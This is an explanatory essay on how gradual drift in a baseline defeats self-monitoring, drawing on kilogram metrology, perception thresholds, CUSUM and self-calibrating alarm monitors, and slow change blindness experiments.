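# Whether self-monitoring can be trusted when its baseline drifts in small steps

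## What does it mean for the standard of self-assessment to drift?

Self-monitoring means checking one's own state or performance with one's own faculties, as when a driver asks whether she is too tired to go on or a pianist listens for signs that his playing has slipped. The check compares how things are now with an idea of what is normal, and that idea can change. If it changes along with the state, in steps too small to notice, every check can pass while the total change grows large.

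The problem belongs mostly to psychology and epistemology, the theory of knowledge. But the clearest example comes from metrology, the science of measurement, where people have measured nearly everything relevant.

### The kilogram in the safe

From 1889, a kilogram was by definition whatever mass a single metal cylinder had. The cylinder, called the International Prototype of the Kilogram, is kept in a vault at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in Sèvres, near Paris. The BIPM dates the end of this definition to 20 May 2019.

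Davis (2003) tells the cylinder's history in *The SI unit of mass*. The cylinder is nine parts platinum to one part iridium and about 39 millimetres high and wide. It stands under three glass bells in a safe that also holds six official copies. Opening the vault takes three keys, each held by a different office. The member states of the Metre Convention, the treaty behind the system, keep national copies.

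The prototype's mass was one kilogram by definition. If it had lost a sliver of metal, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, and the mass of everything else, measured in kilograms, would have risen slightly. This caused practical trouble because the cylinder gathers dirt from the air. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which oversees the bureau, eventually ruled that "the kilogram" meant the mass of the prototype just after it had been washed using the bureau's own procedure.

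The bureau seldom took the prototype out, so by the comparison of 1988–1992 Davis had at most three measurements for each official copy, spread over a century. Of seven cylinders (the six official copies and one that the bureau reserved for special use), six had gained mass relative to the prototype, most of them by about 50 micrograms (50 parts per billion) in a hundred years. Of 27 other cylinders, 22 also seemed to have gained mass.

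A balance gives only the difference between two objects, so it could not show whether the copies or the prototype had changed. The reading is the same if the copy has gained 50 micrograms, if the prototype has lost 50, or if the copy has gained 25 and the prototype has lost 25. The two dozen copies shared an alloy and much of their treatment, so a single cause could have made them all gain mass, even though one cylinder losing mass looks like a simpler explanation. The prototype had a third glass bell and had spent an early period in a partial vacuum, and a metrologist who worked on the comparisons of the 1940s wondered whether these had made it change differently. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for a steady change on either side and left the matter open. He also could not rule out that all the cylinders were drifting together relative to the constants of physics. Nobody had observed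 such a drift, but weighing the cylinders against one another could not have revealed it.

The bureau weighed the prototype against its official copies again in 2014. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, reported that the gap had changed by an average of 1 microgram since the previous comparison, whereas the old rate would have produced a change of about 10. So even the trend that had bothered metrologists for decades may not have been a steady drift.

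The same campaign found a worse error in the bureau's working unit of mass. The prototype was too precious for daily use, so from 1992 the bureau had maintained the unit with a set of working standards, which numbered ten cylinders by 2013. Staff weighed these against each other and used the ones that looked most stable to correct those that had strayed furthest from the rest. In 2013 the bureau estimated the resulting unit's uncertainty at 7 micrograms. When it then weighed the working standards against the prototype, it found that each had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms since 1992, and that the unit they jointly maintained was off by 35 micrograms.

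Stock explained that the bureau had noticed the drift between cylinders in the set but not the drift they shared, because the prototype had stayed in its safe. The cylinders that staff had used most had lost the most mass, which suggested wear from handling. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) still gave wear as the cause. CIPM (2015) recorded the 35 micrograms and noted that the bureau would update certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013.

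### Names for the parts

A *monitor* is whatever does the checking. In Sèvres it was a balance and the people who read it, but it can also be a person's judgement, a detector or a program. The *baseline* is the state or standard that the monitor compares the present to.

A *fixed reference* is a baseline that does not change when the monitored state changes. The prototype was a fixed reference for the working standards, at least while nobody handled it. A *trailing baseline* is continually updated from recent states, so it follows them. The bureau's maintained unit behaved like this, since staff kept rebuilding it from cylinders that were all wearing away.

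*Drift* is a slow change that continues in one direction. *Shared drift* affects the monitor and the thing monitored together, so no difference appears between them. Suppose two working standards each lose 30 micrograms. The balance still shows them level, and anything the staff weigh against either one comes out 30 micrograms too heavy.

A standard is fixed only relative to particular kinds of change. The kilogram prototype was a good fixed reference for detecting wear on the working standards, but it could not be used to detect changes in itself. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed numerical value for the Planck constant, a constant of nature, so the prototype's mass can now differ from one kilogram. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, put it at 12 micrograms under a kilogram from 1 March 2026. The uncertainty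 is 20 micrograms, so the mass may still be exactly one kilogram.

The bureau, which now has twelve working standards, also changed how it uses them. It uses three once every five years, three once a year, and six for everyday calibrations. Wear makes the most-used cylinders lighter than the others, and a balance can detect that difference, which would not exist if all twelve were used and worn equally.

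### Steps below the threshold

Every monitor misses differences that are small enough. Its *threshold* is the smallest difference it detects or reports, and a *sub-threshold step* is a change from the state just before it that is smaller than this threshold.

For human senses, the usual measure of the threshold is the *just noticeable difference*: the smallest change in a stimulus that people detect at least half the time. It is not a constant amount. Weber's law, after the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, makes it a constant proportion of whatever is already there. If I is the intensity of the stimulus and ΔI the just noticeable difference, then

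ΔI / I = k,

where k depends on the sense in question. The law holds over a wide middle range and fails near the extremes.

If k is 0.02 for lifted weights, a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic, someone holding 100 grams needs 2 more grams to notice a difference, and someone holding a kilogram needs 20. If the load starts at 100 grams and grows by 1 per cent at a time, half the threshold, a person who compares each weight only with the one just before won't notice any change, even though the load doubles after 70 steps. If she keeps the original 100 grams in her other hand for comparison, she can notice the difference at the second step, when the load reaches 102.01 grams.

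People will still sometimes notice a step of half the just noticeable difference, because that threshold is only the smallest difference they detect at least half the time. In 70 steps, she may well call out "heavier" more than once. She may also call it out when nothing has changed, so with steps this small there is no single moment at which she has good reason to believe her own report.

In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré describes people who could not tell a 10-gram weight A from an 11-gram weight B, or B from a 12-gram weight C, but could easily tell A from C. If "feels the same" meant "equals", then A = B and B = C, yet A < C. Poincaré resolved this contradiction by concluding that A and B really differ and that the senses are too coarse to register the difference. He did not think better instruments would remove the problem. A microscope might let an observer tell A from B, but there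 would then be some D between them that the observer could tell from neither. Similarly, a more sensitive monitor can detect smaller changes, but it will still miss a series of steps that are each below its threshold.

Sameness to an observer, then, does not carry over from one pair to the next. Theories of preference in economics generally assumed that indifference does carry over, and the economist Armstrong was one of the first to argue that it does not always do so. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, then made a study of the kind of indifference that does not. His illustration was 401 cups of coffee, each with a hundredth of a sugar cube more than the last. A drinker who likes one cube and dislikes five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups and not at all indifferent between the first and the last. (Philosophers have used similar chains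 to argue about whether people can always know their own condition.)

The drinker will still notice the change at once if he tastes the first cup and then the last. The problem arises only when he tastes the cups in order and judges each by the one before.

### Three ways to miss a change in oneself

People tend to run three different failures together, probably because all of them end with somebody who feels fine and is not.

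In one kind of drift, each step is too small to sense. A man who gains 20 grams a day cannot feel the difference from yesterday, and a bathroom scale that reads to the nearest 100 grams usually won't show it either. After a year he is about seven kilograms heavier. His idea of a normal weight may not have changed, but no single day gave him a reason to compare himself with it. When people miss a large visible change because it happens gradually, psychologists call it *slow change blindness*. A related effect, *serial dependence*, pulls present perception towards what a person perceived just before, which could make a small step seem even smaller. To show that step size is to blame, an experimenter has to measure the smallest change people can detect, then show them the first and last states side by side. If they missed the change as it happened but see it at once in this comparison, their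 eyesight was good enough to detect it.

The baseline can also move with the state being assessed, and the steps need not be small. Suppose a woman used to call fifty hours a heavy week at work and now calls sixty an ordinary one. She noticed when her hours went up, and they are on her timesheet, but her standard for "heavy" has changed. If she rates her workload as moderate in both years, the two ratings mean different things. Researchers use the term *response shift* for a change in self-ratings that comes from such a change of standard. Measuring how finely she can tell one week from another would not reveal it. Useful evidence would be her old ratings alongside the hours she worked at the time, or a new rating of the old fifty-hour week by her present standard.

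In the remaining failure, the faculty that does the checking is itself impaired. A man who has had four drinks asks himself whether he is fit to drive. The change in him is large, it took two hours, and he may remember quite well what sober driving is like. But the alcohol has also affected the judgment he uses to make the comparison, and trying harder will not undo that. Evidence of this failure requires separate measures of how well he performs and how well he thinks he performs. A breath test from a friend would also give him *higher-order evidence*, the philosophers' term for evidence about whether one's own thinking is reliable, rather than about the matter one is thinking about.

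The working standards in Sèvres were close to a pure case of a moving baseline. They lost between 18 and 88 micrograms, far more than the smallest change the bureau's modern balances could detect, since those repeat a weighing to within about a microgram. The balances correctly measured the differences between cylinders, but the cylinders had all become lighter. A more precise balance would have given the same differences to another decimal place.

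In people, the three failures rarely occur separately. Someone who sleeps too little for weeks might lose alertness in small steps, come to think of the reduced alertness as normal, and assess themselves while their judgment is impaired. If such a person reports feeling fine in an experiment, the report alone does not show which of the three failures is responsible, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

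### What a self-monitor can be asked to do

"Can self-monitoring be trusted?" is too loose a question to have an answer. A better one has three parts: which changes can a self-monitor catch, with what baseline, and at what cost in false alarms? In symbols, a simple monitor reports a change when

|x − b| > τ,

where x is the present state as the monitor registers it, b the baseline and τ the threshold. Small steps keep x close to its own recent values. A trailing baseline carries b along after x. An impaired faculty gets x wrong, or b, or the comparison between them. How slow a drift has to be to stay under τ for good is then a matter of arithmetic.

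Setting τ to zero would cause false alarms, which are reports of change when nothing that matters has changed. Between 1899 and 1911 the bureau checked 25 of the early cylinders, and it issued a new certificate only if a mass had moved by more than 50 micrograms from its 1889 value. Its measurements were good to about 10 micrograms. The wide margin kept it from changing certificates because of noise, but it would also have left a real loss of 40 micrograms uncorrected. At the next verification, which ended in 1954, the bureau gave every participating cylinder a new certificate. This updated the recorded values, but anyone who looked only at the latest certificate would have measured later changes from the new value instead of the 1889 value.

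Keeping the oldest baseline also has limits. A fifty-year-old runner who compares her times with those she ran at twenty will see a decline every day. She already expects this from ageing, and the comparison won't help her notice when she falls ill. Her times from last month are a much better baseline for detecting illness, but they will hardly show the effects of ageing.

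## When does a moving baseline hide a change?

A trailing baseline hides a drift when it can move as fast as the state it tracks. Two of the monitor's settings determine how fast the baseline can move, and calculating that speed takes only school algebra.

Take the temperature of a bearing in a machine, x, and a monitor that keeps a baseline b. At each reading the monitor computes the gap x − b and sounds an alarm if the gap is larger than a threshold h. Then it moves the baseline part of the way towards the reading:

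new b = b + a(x − b)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the baseline follows the readings. If a is 0, the baseline never moves. If a is 1, the baseline is the previous reading, so the monitor is like someone who compares each weight only with the last one lifted. For values in between, the baseline is an average of past readings, with older ones counting for less.

### The gap stops growing

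Suppose x and b start out equal and x then rises by r at every step. Each update closes a fraction a of the gap, and the next rise adds r, so

new gap = (1 − a) × old gap + r

While the gap is small, the update takes away less than the rise adds, so the gap grows. A bigger gap means a bigger update, and the update balances the rise when a × gap = r. The gap therefore climbs towards r/a and never passes it. If r/a is less than h, the alarm never sounds, however large the total change.

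With a = 0.05, a threshold of h = 1 degree and r = 0.04 degrees per reading, the gap between the reading and the baseline approaches 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 degrees, which is below the threshold. It reaches 0.74 degrees after 50 readings and is within 0.01 degrees of the limit after 100. After 1,000 readings the bearing is 40 degrees hotter, but the gap is still 0.8 degrees because the baseline has risen by 39.2. A monitor with the same threshold and a fixed reference raises an alarm at reading 26, when the bearing is 1.04 degrees above its starting temperature.

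If the bearing had heated by 40 degrees in one jump, the trailing monitor would have sounded its alarm at once and kept sounding it for 72 readings. A somewhat faster drift would also have set it off. At 0.06 degrees per reading, the gap approaches 1.2 degrees, and the alarm sounds at step 35, after the bearing has warmed by 2.1 degrees. The monitor detects a steady drift only if it is faster than a × h, which here is 0.05 degrees per reading.

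The alarm is certain never to sound only if the readings contain no noise. If they scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the drift of 0.04 pushes about one reading in six over the threshold, whereas fewer than one in a million would cross it with no drift. With a scatter of 0.05 degrees, the drift sets off the alarm about once in 25,000 readings. Noise can therefore reveal a drift, but only to someone who tracks how often the alarm sounds, because a single alarm shows a gap of about one degree and gives no sign of a 40-degree change.

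### What a fixed reference costs

With a fixed reference, the alarm that detected the drift at step 26 will keep sounding at every later reading, and it will do the same after a harmless change. Suppose the operators give the machine heavier work and the bearing runs 2 degrees warmer from then on, as expected. The alarm will sound until somebody resets the reference. With a trailing baseline, it will sound for 14 readings and then stop as the baseline adjusts to the new temperature.

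Changing a only moves the monitor along this trade-off. With h = 1:

| a | Fastest drift that stays hidden, per reading | Alarms after a harmless jump of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 69 |
| 0 (fixed reference) | none, once the total passes 1 | every reading until a reset |

Making the baseline five times slower cuts the fastest drift that can stay hidden to a fifth of its speed, but makes false alarms last about five times as long. The best row depends on how often harmless jumps happen and how much harm a missed drift would do, and neither can be worked out from the algebra.

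Designers of smoke detectors face the same choice. A simple detector sounds when its sensor signal reaches a fixed threshold. Over the years, dust collects in the sensing chamber and raises the signal even in clean air, until the detector starts giving false alarms. Manufacturers can prevent this by raising the threshold along with the signal, but a slowly smouldering fire also raises the signal, and the same compensation can then delay the alarm or keep it from sounding.

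The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Fire Detection and Alarm Systems* (2024), which adopts the international standard ISO 7240-7 unchanged, addresses this by assuming that any fire dangerous to life or property raises the signal by at least a quarter of the original threshold per hour. A detector without compensation would respond to such a fire within four hours, and one with compensation is allowed up to 1.6 times as long, or 6.4 hours. If the threshold rises steadily, it can therefore rise by at most about 9.4 per cent of its original value per hour. The standard sets no limit on the time to alarm for fires that develop more slowly than the assumed minimum. Tests with smoke that thickens very slowly are impractical, so assessors may analyse the circuit and software instead.

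The standard also caps the total compensation at 60 per cent of the original threshold. Because the threshold can never exceed 1.6 times its starting value, it cannot follow a rising signal for ever, as it could with only a speed limit. If the bearing monitor's baseline could climb no more than 0.6 degrees from where it began, the alarm would sound at step 41, with the bearing 1.64 degrees hotter, instead of never. But once dust has used up the 60 per cent allowance, more dust makes the detector oversensitive again.

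### Adding up deviations too small to report

One reading half a degree high does not justify an alarm, but thirty in a row might. The monitors described so far cannot take such a run into account because they evaluate each gap separately. Bourazas, in lecture slides on process control, makes the same criticism of traditional factory control charts, which use only the current observation and discard the recent history.

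In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead. His cumulative sum test, usually shortened to CUSUM, takes each reading, subtracts a stored reference value, subtracts a further fixed amount called the allowance, and adds what remains to the total. If the total falls below zero, the test resets it to zero. When the total reaches a set limit, the alarm sounds. With m for the stored reference and k for the allowance,

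new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + x − m − k)

Suppose the bearing runs a steady 0.5 degrees above its reference, the allowance is 0.25 and the limit is 4. Each reading adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to the total, which reaches 4 at reading 16. An alarm with a threshold of 1 degree would not have gone off at any of those readings.

The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up. When nothing has changed, the deviations average zero, so the total tends to lose 0.25 per reading and stays near the bottom. Basseville and Nikiforov's textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives the test in several ways and sets the allowance at half the change that the user wants to detect. The total then tends to fall before a change of that size and rise at the same rate after it.

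The reset matters just as much. Without it, a thousand normal readings would leave the total at about −250, and a bearing that then began to run half a degree hot would need another thousand readings just to bring the total back to zero. A simpler worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* leaves out both the allowance and the reset. The summed deviations from a target of 50 stay close to zero for seven groups of measurements and begin to climb at the eighth, when the process mean went up.

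The test also catches the drift that the trailing baseline missed. If the bearing warms by 0.04 degrees per reading, the first six deviations are smaller than the allowance and the total stays at zero. After that, each reading adds slightly more than the last, and the total passes 4 at step 20. The bearing is then 0.8 degrees above its starting temperature, and a plain alarm with a fixed reference would take another six readings to sound.

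This performance depends on m, the normal value before the change. Basseville and Nikiforov basically assume that the user knows it, which in practice means that somebody measured and recorded it. If a trailing baseline replaces m, the drift of 0.04 still sets off the alarm, because the gap of 0.8 is well above the allowance. But with a drift of 0.01, the gap settles at 0.2. Each reading then contributes −0.05, so the total stays at zero while the bearing heats by 10 degrees over 1,000 readings. With the stored reference, the same drift sets off the alarm at step 53, when the temperature has risen about half a degree. Adding up deviations from a trailing baseline therefore lowers the maximum speed at which a drift stays hidden from a × h to a × k, but doesn't reduce it to zero.

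A stored reference also has to be fairly accurate. If m is 0.3 degrees too low, every normal reading adds 0.05 on average, and with little noise the test gives a false alarm at about reading 80. Smaller errors may do little harm. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) simulates a different kind of monitor, which estimates the normal failure rate from an initial sample. When the true rate was 10, contaminating 5 per cent of that sample moved the average estimate to 10.48, and contaminating 10 per cent moved it to 10.77, with little damage to performance. The paper warns against taking this as a general guarantee. The same monitor had more difficulty with gradual change. When the failure rate climbed steadily from 10 to 40 over fifty observations, the first signal came on average 22.65 observations after the climb began, when the rate had already more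 than doubled.

### Monitors that set their own alarm rate

Operators of an automatic monitor often cannot find out which of its alarms were right, but they can control how many they get. A common solution is a self-calibrating monitor, which continually adjusts its threshold so that a chosen share of readings, say one in ten, sets off an alarm. In the preprint *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) works out what such a monitor misses.

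The monitor receives a stream of scores, where a high score suggests trouble, and after each score it changes its threshold q by the rule

new q = q + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't, α is the target share of alarms, and η (eta) sets how fast the threshold moves. In Atarmla's simulations α is 0.1 and η is 0.05, so an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a reading without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. One alarm therefore offsets nine readings without one. As long as the threshold isn't trending up or down, one reading in ten produces an alarm, whether or not anything is wrong.

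The other results follow from adding up this rule over many readings. The threshold's total change is η times the number of alarms in excess of the target, or

excess alarms = (final q − initial q) / η

Suppose a fault makes every score jump by δ (delta) and stay there. The threshold eventually settles δ higher than it would have been, so the fault produces δ/η extra alarms in total, give or take one. A jump of 1 produces 20 extra alarms. The total is the same whether the fault lasts a day or a year, because the alarm rate returns to one in ten once the threshold has caught up. Atarmla's proof compares two monitors that receive identical noise, only one of them with the fault, and shows that their thresholds end up δ apart. In 50 simulated runs for each of six jump sizes from 0.5 to 3, the number of extra alarms matched the prediction exactly every time.

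If the scores instead rise by c at every reading, the threshold has to rise by c per reading to keep up, and this takes an extra alarm rate of c/η. A rise of 0.004 per reading adds 0.08, so the alarm rate goes from 0.10 to 0.18 and stays there however far the scores climb. This is the ratio r/a in another form, with the speed of the drift divided by the speed of adaptation. There is an upper limit, since even an alarm at every reading raises the threshold by only 0.045. A drift at that speed or above outruns the monitor, and the alarm rate goes to 1. (Atarmla takes Hong's experiments on simulated robots, whose monitors absorbed slow drifts as normal variation, to be a case of the same mechanism.)

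In one simulation, a sudden jump of four standard deviations of the noise raised the alarm rate, averaged over a moving window, to a peak of 0.26 before it fell back to the target of 0.10. A slow ramp to eight standard deviations never raised the rate above 0.14. By the formula for excess alarms, the ramp must have produced about 160 of them and the jump about 80, but the ramp's were spread so thinly over time that an operator glancing at the alarm rate would have seen little out of the ordinary.

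Counting alarms over a longer window can recover that evidence. The number of excess alarms in any window equals the change in the threshold over that window divided by η, so counting alarms over a month is equivalent to comparing today's threshold with last month's. The old alarm log therefore serves as a stored reference, although nobody kept it for that purpose. For the simulated monitor, Atarmla's formula gives a window of about 480 readings to detect a drift of 0.001 per reading at three standard deviations, and about 960 readings for a drift half as fast.

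Those windows are short because the alarm count varies much less than it would if the alarms were independent. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one a little less likely. An engineer who assumes independence will overestimate the normal variation and need about 2,000 readings to detect the first drift and 8,100 to detect the second. Atarmla compared the two approaches in 40 runs with a window of 800 readings, after setting them so that neither gave a false report on streams without drift. When drift added 1.6 percentage points to the alarm rate, the check calibrated to the actual variation detected it in every run, while the check that assumed independence detected it in 12 per cent.

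Adjusting η doesn't remove the difficulty. A higher value makes the monitor settle sooner after a harmless jump, with fewer extra alarms, but it also reduces the effect of any given ramp on the alarm rate. Finding the ramp in the log shows that the scores are drifting, but not whether the cause is a fault or something harmless, such as a warm summer.

### Faults that look like harmless drift

Atarmla's most general result addresses that last problem and applies to any monitor that uses a single stream of readings. Suppose harmless causes can move the state up or down by as much as v per reading from a known starting value. The operators tolerate this drift, so they require the chance of a false alarm to be at most, say, 10 per cent for every such drift. Which faults does this requirement hide?

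The readings contain only the sum of the harmless drift, the fault and the noise. Sometimes the harmless drift and the fault add up to a path that harmless drift could have taken alone. The readings then have exactly the same probabilities as they would if harmless drift had taken that path and there were no fault. The operators required the chance of an alarm to be at most 10 per cent when there is no fault, so it is also at most 10 per cent with this fault. Using a cleverer rule or waiting longer won't help. Atarmla describes this proof as deliberately elementary.

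Suppose the tolerated drift speed v is 0.04 degrees per reading. A fault that heats the bearing by 0.03 per reading, with nothing else going on, looks just like harmless drift at 0.03. It stays hidden even after 1,000 readings, when it has added 30 degrees. A fault of 0.06 is too fast to pass for harmless drift by itself, but if the bearing would otherwise have been cooling at 0.02, the net change is 0.04 and the fault is hidden too. The fastest fault that can stay hidden is 0.08, combined with harmless cooling at 0.04, which gives Atarmla's figure of twice the tolerated speed.

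Atarmla concludes that every fault up to 2v is "invisible to any monitor" that keeps the guarantee. This is a stronger claim than the proof supports. Suppose the fault heats the bearing by 0.06 degrees per reading and there is no harmless drift. By reading 300 the bearing is 18 degrees above its starting value, while harmless drift alone could have raised it by at most 12. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the operators can sound the alarm when reading 300 is more than 15 degrees above the start. This rule gives a false alarm at most once in about 740 cases, far below the 10 per cent they allow, and it misses the fault equally rarely.

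So a fault between v and 2v is hidden only while harmless drift pulls the other way by enough to bring the sum back under v. Slower faults can be hidden without opposing drift, but harmless drift in the same direction can expose them. For example, a fault of 0.03 plus harmless warming of 0.03 gives 0.06, which the same rule would detect. The theorem therefore identifies a set of hidden pairs, each made up of a fault and a harmless drift. A later bound in Atarmla's paper supports this narrower reading, since it limits the chance of detection by how far the sum of the two lies from the tolerated drifts.

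The result is also a worst case, as Atarmla notes. It protects every permitted harmless drift equally, even those that almost never happen, so someone who knows more about the harmless causes can often do better. In a smoke detector, for instance, dust pushes the clean-air signal up. If the only harmless drift is upward, it can't offset an upward fault, and the whole band between v and 2v becomes detectable again.

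Knowing how common each cause is helps with slower faults. Suppose that, of every hundred bearings in a factory, one warms harmlessly at 0.03 per reading and five warm at the same rate because they are failing. The readings from the six look alike, but an engineer who knows these figures should inspect them all. Doing so gives up the guarantee of a low false-alarm rate, because the harmless bearing now sets off an alarm every time. The monitor's certifier may be unable to accept that if the guarantee covered every harmless drift and not just the average one.

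## Do people notice slow changes in what they perceive?

A factory monitor follows a rule that its designer chose, so anyone who knows the rule can calculate which drifts it will miss. Nobody has such a rule for human perception, so psychologists have to show people slow changes and see which ones they miss. Popular accounts tend to cite the story of the frog in slowly heated water instead of these experiments.

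### The boiling frog

In the usual story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that heats up slowly stays until it cooks. The story goes back to real experiments, which seemed to contradict each other.

In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog whose brain he had removed stayed in water as he heated it, while an intact frog tried to get out at 25 °C. Three years later Heinzmann reported that even an intact frog would stay if the heating was slow enough, and Carl Fratscher agreed in 1875. In two of Fratscher's experiments, the water warmed from about 20 °C to 38 °C in one and 36.5 °C in the other, over roughly two and a quarter hours. Each frog stayed in the water and eventually stopped breathing. In another experiment, he took half an hour to heat the water from 21 °C to 25 °C, then heated it from 26 °C to 29 °C in five minutes. That frog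 became very agitated and tried to escape.

William Sedgwick reviewed this work in 1888 and attributed the disagreement to the speed of heating. Goltz had heated his water by 3.8 degrees per minute, Heinzmann by a little under 0.2, and Fratscher by about 0.13 in the experiments where the frog stayed.

Modern biologists mostly reject the story. The zoologist Victor Hutchison described how frogs in water that warms by about 1 °C per minute grow more active and eventually jump out if they can. Fratscher heated his frogs much more slowly, so this doesn't contradict him. In a closer test in 2018, physiologists in São Paulo warmed bullfrogs in a dry container at between 0.17 and 0.87 °C per minute. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the speed of heating made no difference. Of 15 severely dehydrated frogs, eight stayed and died. The slowest rate was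 about the same as Heinzmann's but still faster than Fratscher's, so Fratscher may have been right about his own frogs. Either way, the story is wrong that a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, because the frog dies.

Even if Fratscher was right, his frogs are not evidence about people. A frog that sits still may not have felt the heat, or may have felt it and failed to act, and it cannot report which. A frog's sensitivity to warmth also doesn't show how well a person can see, hear or judge.

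### Changes in plain view

People miss large changes in a scene if something interrupts their view, such as a blink, a cut in a film or a flash of blank screen. Psychologists call this change blindness. Until 2000, most of them assumed that the interruption was necessary, because a change in full view would draw attention.

In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested whether people notice slow changes by dissolving one photograph into another over 12 seconds. In some pairs an object, such as a chimney on a house, faded in or out, and in others an object changed colour. The viewers knew that something was changing and had to click on it. Other groups saw the same pairs with a quarter-second blank between the two versions, or with no transition, and some people saw only one photograph and guessed what the experimenters would change.

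| How people saw the pair | Added or removed objects found | Colour changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Instant switch | 97% | 92% |
| 12-second dissolve | 64% | 31% |
| Switch during a short blank | 57% | 41% |
| One photograph, guessing | 16% | 20% |

The groups were small, with 9 to 13 people in each. Guessing also inflates the other results. If people who missed a colour change guessed right a fifth of the time, participants actually saw only about 14 per cent of the slow colour changes. The higher rate for objects may be partly due to the dissolve, because a half-faded chimney looks odd, whereas a car could be any colour between red and blue.

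The instant switch shows that the changes were big enough to see. Viewers could also see them during the dissolve if they happened to attend to the right spot, so the gradual changes were visible but too weak to attract attention. Simons and colleagues suggested that people trust a visible change to catch their eye, and so don't memorise the picture. One participant in a pilot study realised that this wasn't working, and began to study each picture at the start, close her eyes until the film had ended, and then look for the difference. Her memory of the opening picture gave her a fixed reference, so she could look for one large change instead of 144 small steps.

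The changed areas covered only about 2 per cent of the picture on average, so people could have missed a change by looking elsewhere. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, made this less likely by using cartoons in which a large coloured area near the middle, such as a car or the floor of a room, faded from one colour to another over 16 seconds. The clips also contained one to three quick changes, such as a window appearing, so the experimenters could ask people what changes they had noticed without giving away the slow one.

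In the first experiment 923 people watched one clip each, and 12 per cent of them mentioned the slow change. They reported 44 per cent of the quick ones. Almost nobody noticed a slow change from yellow to orange, but about a quarter noticed one from blue to yellow. Yellow and orange are not hard to tell apart, though. When the experimenters sped up the yellow-to-orange change in three clips where everyone had missed it, nearly 80 per cent of a new group reported it.

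The quick changes might have distracted people, so the group dropped them in a later experiment. In that one, 58 people watched three clips each and together noticed four of the 174 slow changes. The 12 per cent from the first experiment is probably a better guide to slow colour changes in general, since it includes the colour pairs that people found easiest.

### Overwritten, never compared, or pulled towards the past

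People may miss these changes because the new state overwrites their memory of the old one, leaving nothing to compare. Or they may remember both states but never compare them. More recently, some researchers have proposed that a changing object looks more like its earlier self than it really is, so the change appears smaller.

In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated the view of a natural scene one degree at a time. People often thought the view had not changed even when it differed considerably from the original. But the people who had missed the rotation reliably noticed when the experimenters returned the scene to the starting view in one step.

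This result fits overwriting. In terms of the bearing monitor, the baseline had followed the readings so closely that a return to the true starting point produced a large gap. For someone still using the first view as the standard, the return would have removed a difference instead of creating one. The result therefore counts against the idea that people keep the original standard but forget to consult it, although a weaker trace of the first view could survive in memory.

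Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, looked for such traces using the same kind of clip. As soon as the clip ended, they covered the picture, and a recorded word named the part that had changed colour. The cover was either plain grey, which leaves a very short-lived visual memory intact, or a busy cartoon, which disrupts that memory. The picture then came back with that part in its first colour, its last colour or another colour, and people said whether it matched what they had seen just before the cover.

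After the grey cover, people accepted the last colour more often than the first. After the cartoon, they accepted the first and last colours about equally often, but were less likely to accept a colour from the other side of the colour wheel. Another group watched clips in which the colour never changed. After the cartoon, they accepted a neighbouring colour that had never been on the screen about as readily as the real one.

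Frey and colleagues concluded that people form two memories of the changing object. One is precise but lasts only moments and keeps getting replaced. The other lasts longer but is too coarse to tell yellow from orange. Comparing the two wouldn't reveal the change, because neither holds a precise record of how the object first looked. The evidence for two separate memories is a little weak, because the difference between the effects of the two covers was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second, which had twice as many people.

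In that second experiment, after people had judged the colour of the object that had changed, the experimenters asked what changes they had noticed during the clip. Of the 417 people, 403 (96.6 per cent) had missed the slow change, and only 14 mentioned it or gave an answer that might have referred to it.

If people miss slow changes because their memory for colour is coarse, they should notice a slow change between two colours that even a coarse memory can tell apart. Frey and colleagues make this prediction, and say that if people missed such a change, it would favour the idea that they don't compare the colours. Their earlier clips, which included purple turning to orange and blue turning to yellow, come close to testing this. People noticed the blue-to-yellow change most often, but about three quarters of viewers still missed it. This suggests that coarse memory is not the whole explanation,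 and that people sometimes fail to make a comparison that would have worked. It isn't conclusive, because the experimenters didn't check what those viewers remembered.

### The couch that became a boat

The idea that a changing object looks like its earlier self rests on serial dependence, the pull of perception towards the recent past. This pull is usually helpful, because a couch rarely changes colour even though the light falling on it often does.

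Manassi and Whitney (2022) found signs that people underestimate slow changes in faces. After watching a face slowly age, people judged it to be younger than it was, and after watching one slowly grow younger, they judged it to be older. But participants judged the face only once, at the end of the clip, so they might have reported an average of everything they had seen. Manassi and Whitney argued against this explanation by showing that the bias changed when the face went through the same range in separate steps. However, separate steps may attract attention, so the two kinds of clip might differ in more than smoothness.

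Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, measured people's colour judgements at many points during a slow change. About 200 people each watched a cartoon couch once. Its hue changed steadily for a random time of up to 40 seconds, and then they picked its colour from a colour wheel. Nobody knew beforehand that the couch could change, and each person answered only once, so no earlier question could reveal this. Together, the answers covered the whole range of the change.

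For every 10 degrees that the couch's colour moved around the colour circle, the colour people reported moved by about 7, so the error grew as the change went on. People who watched for the full 40 seconds chose roughly the colour the couch had been 13 seconds earlier.

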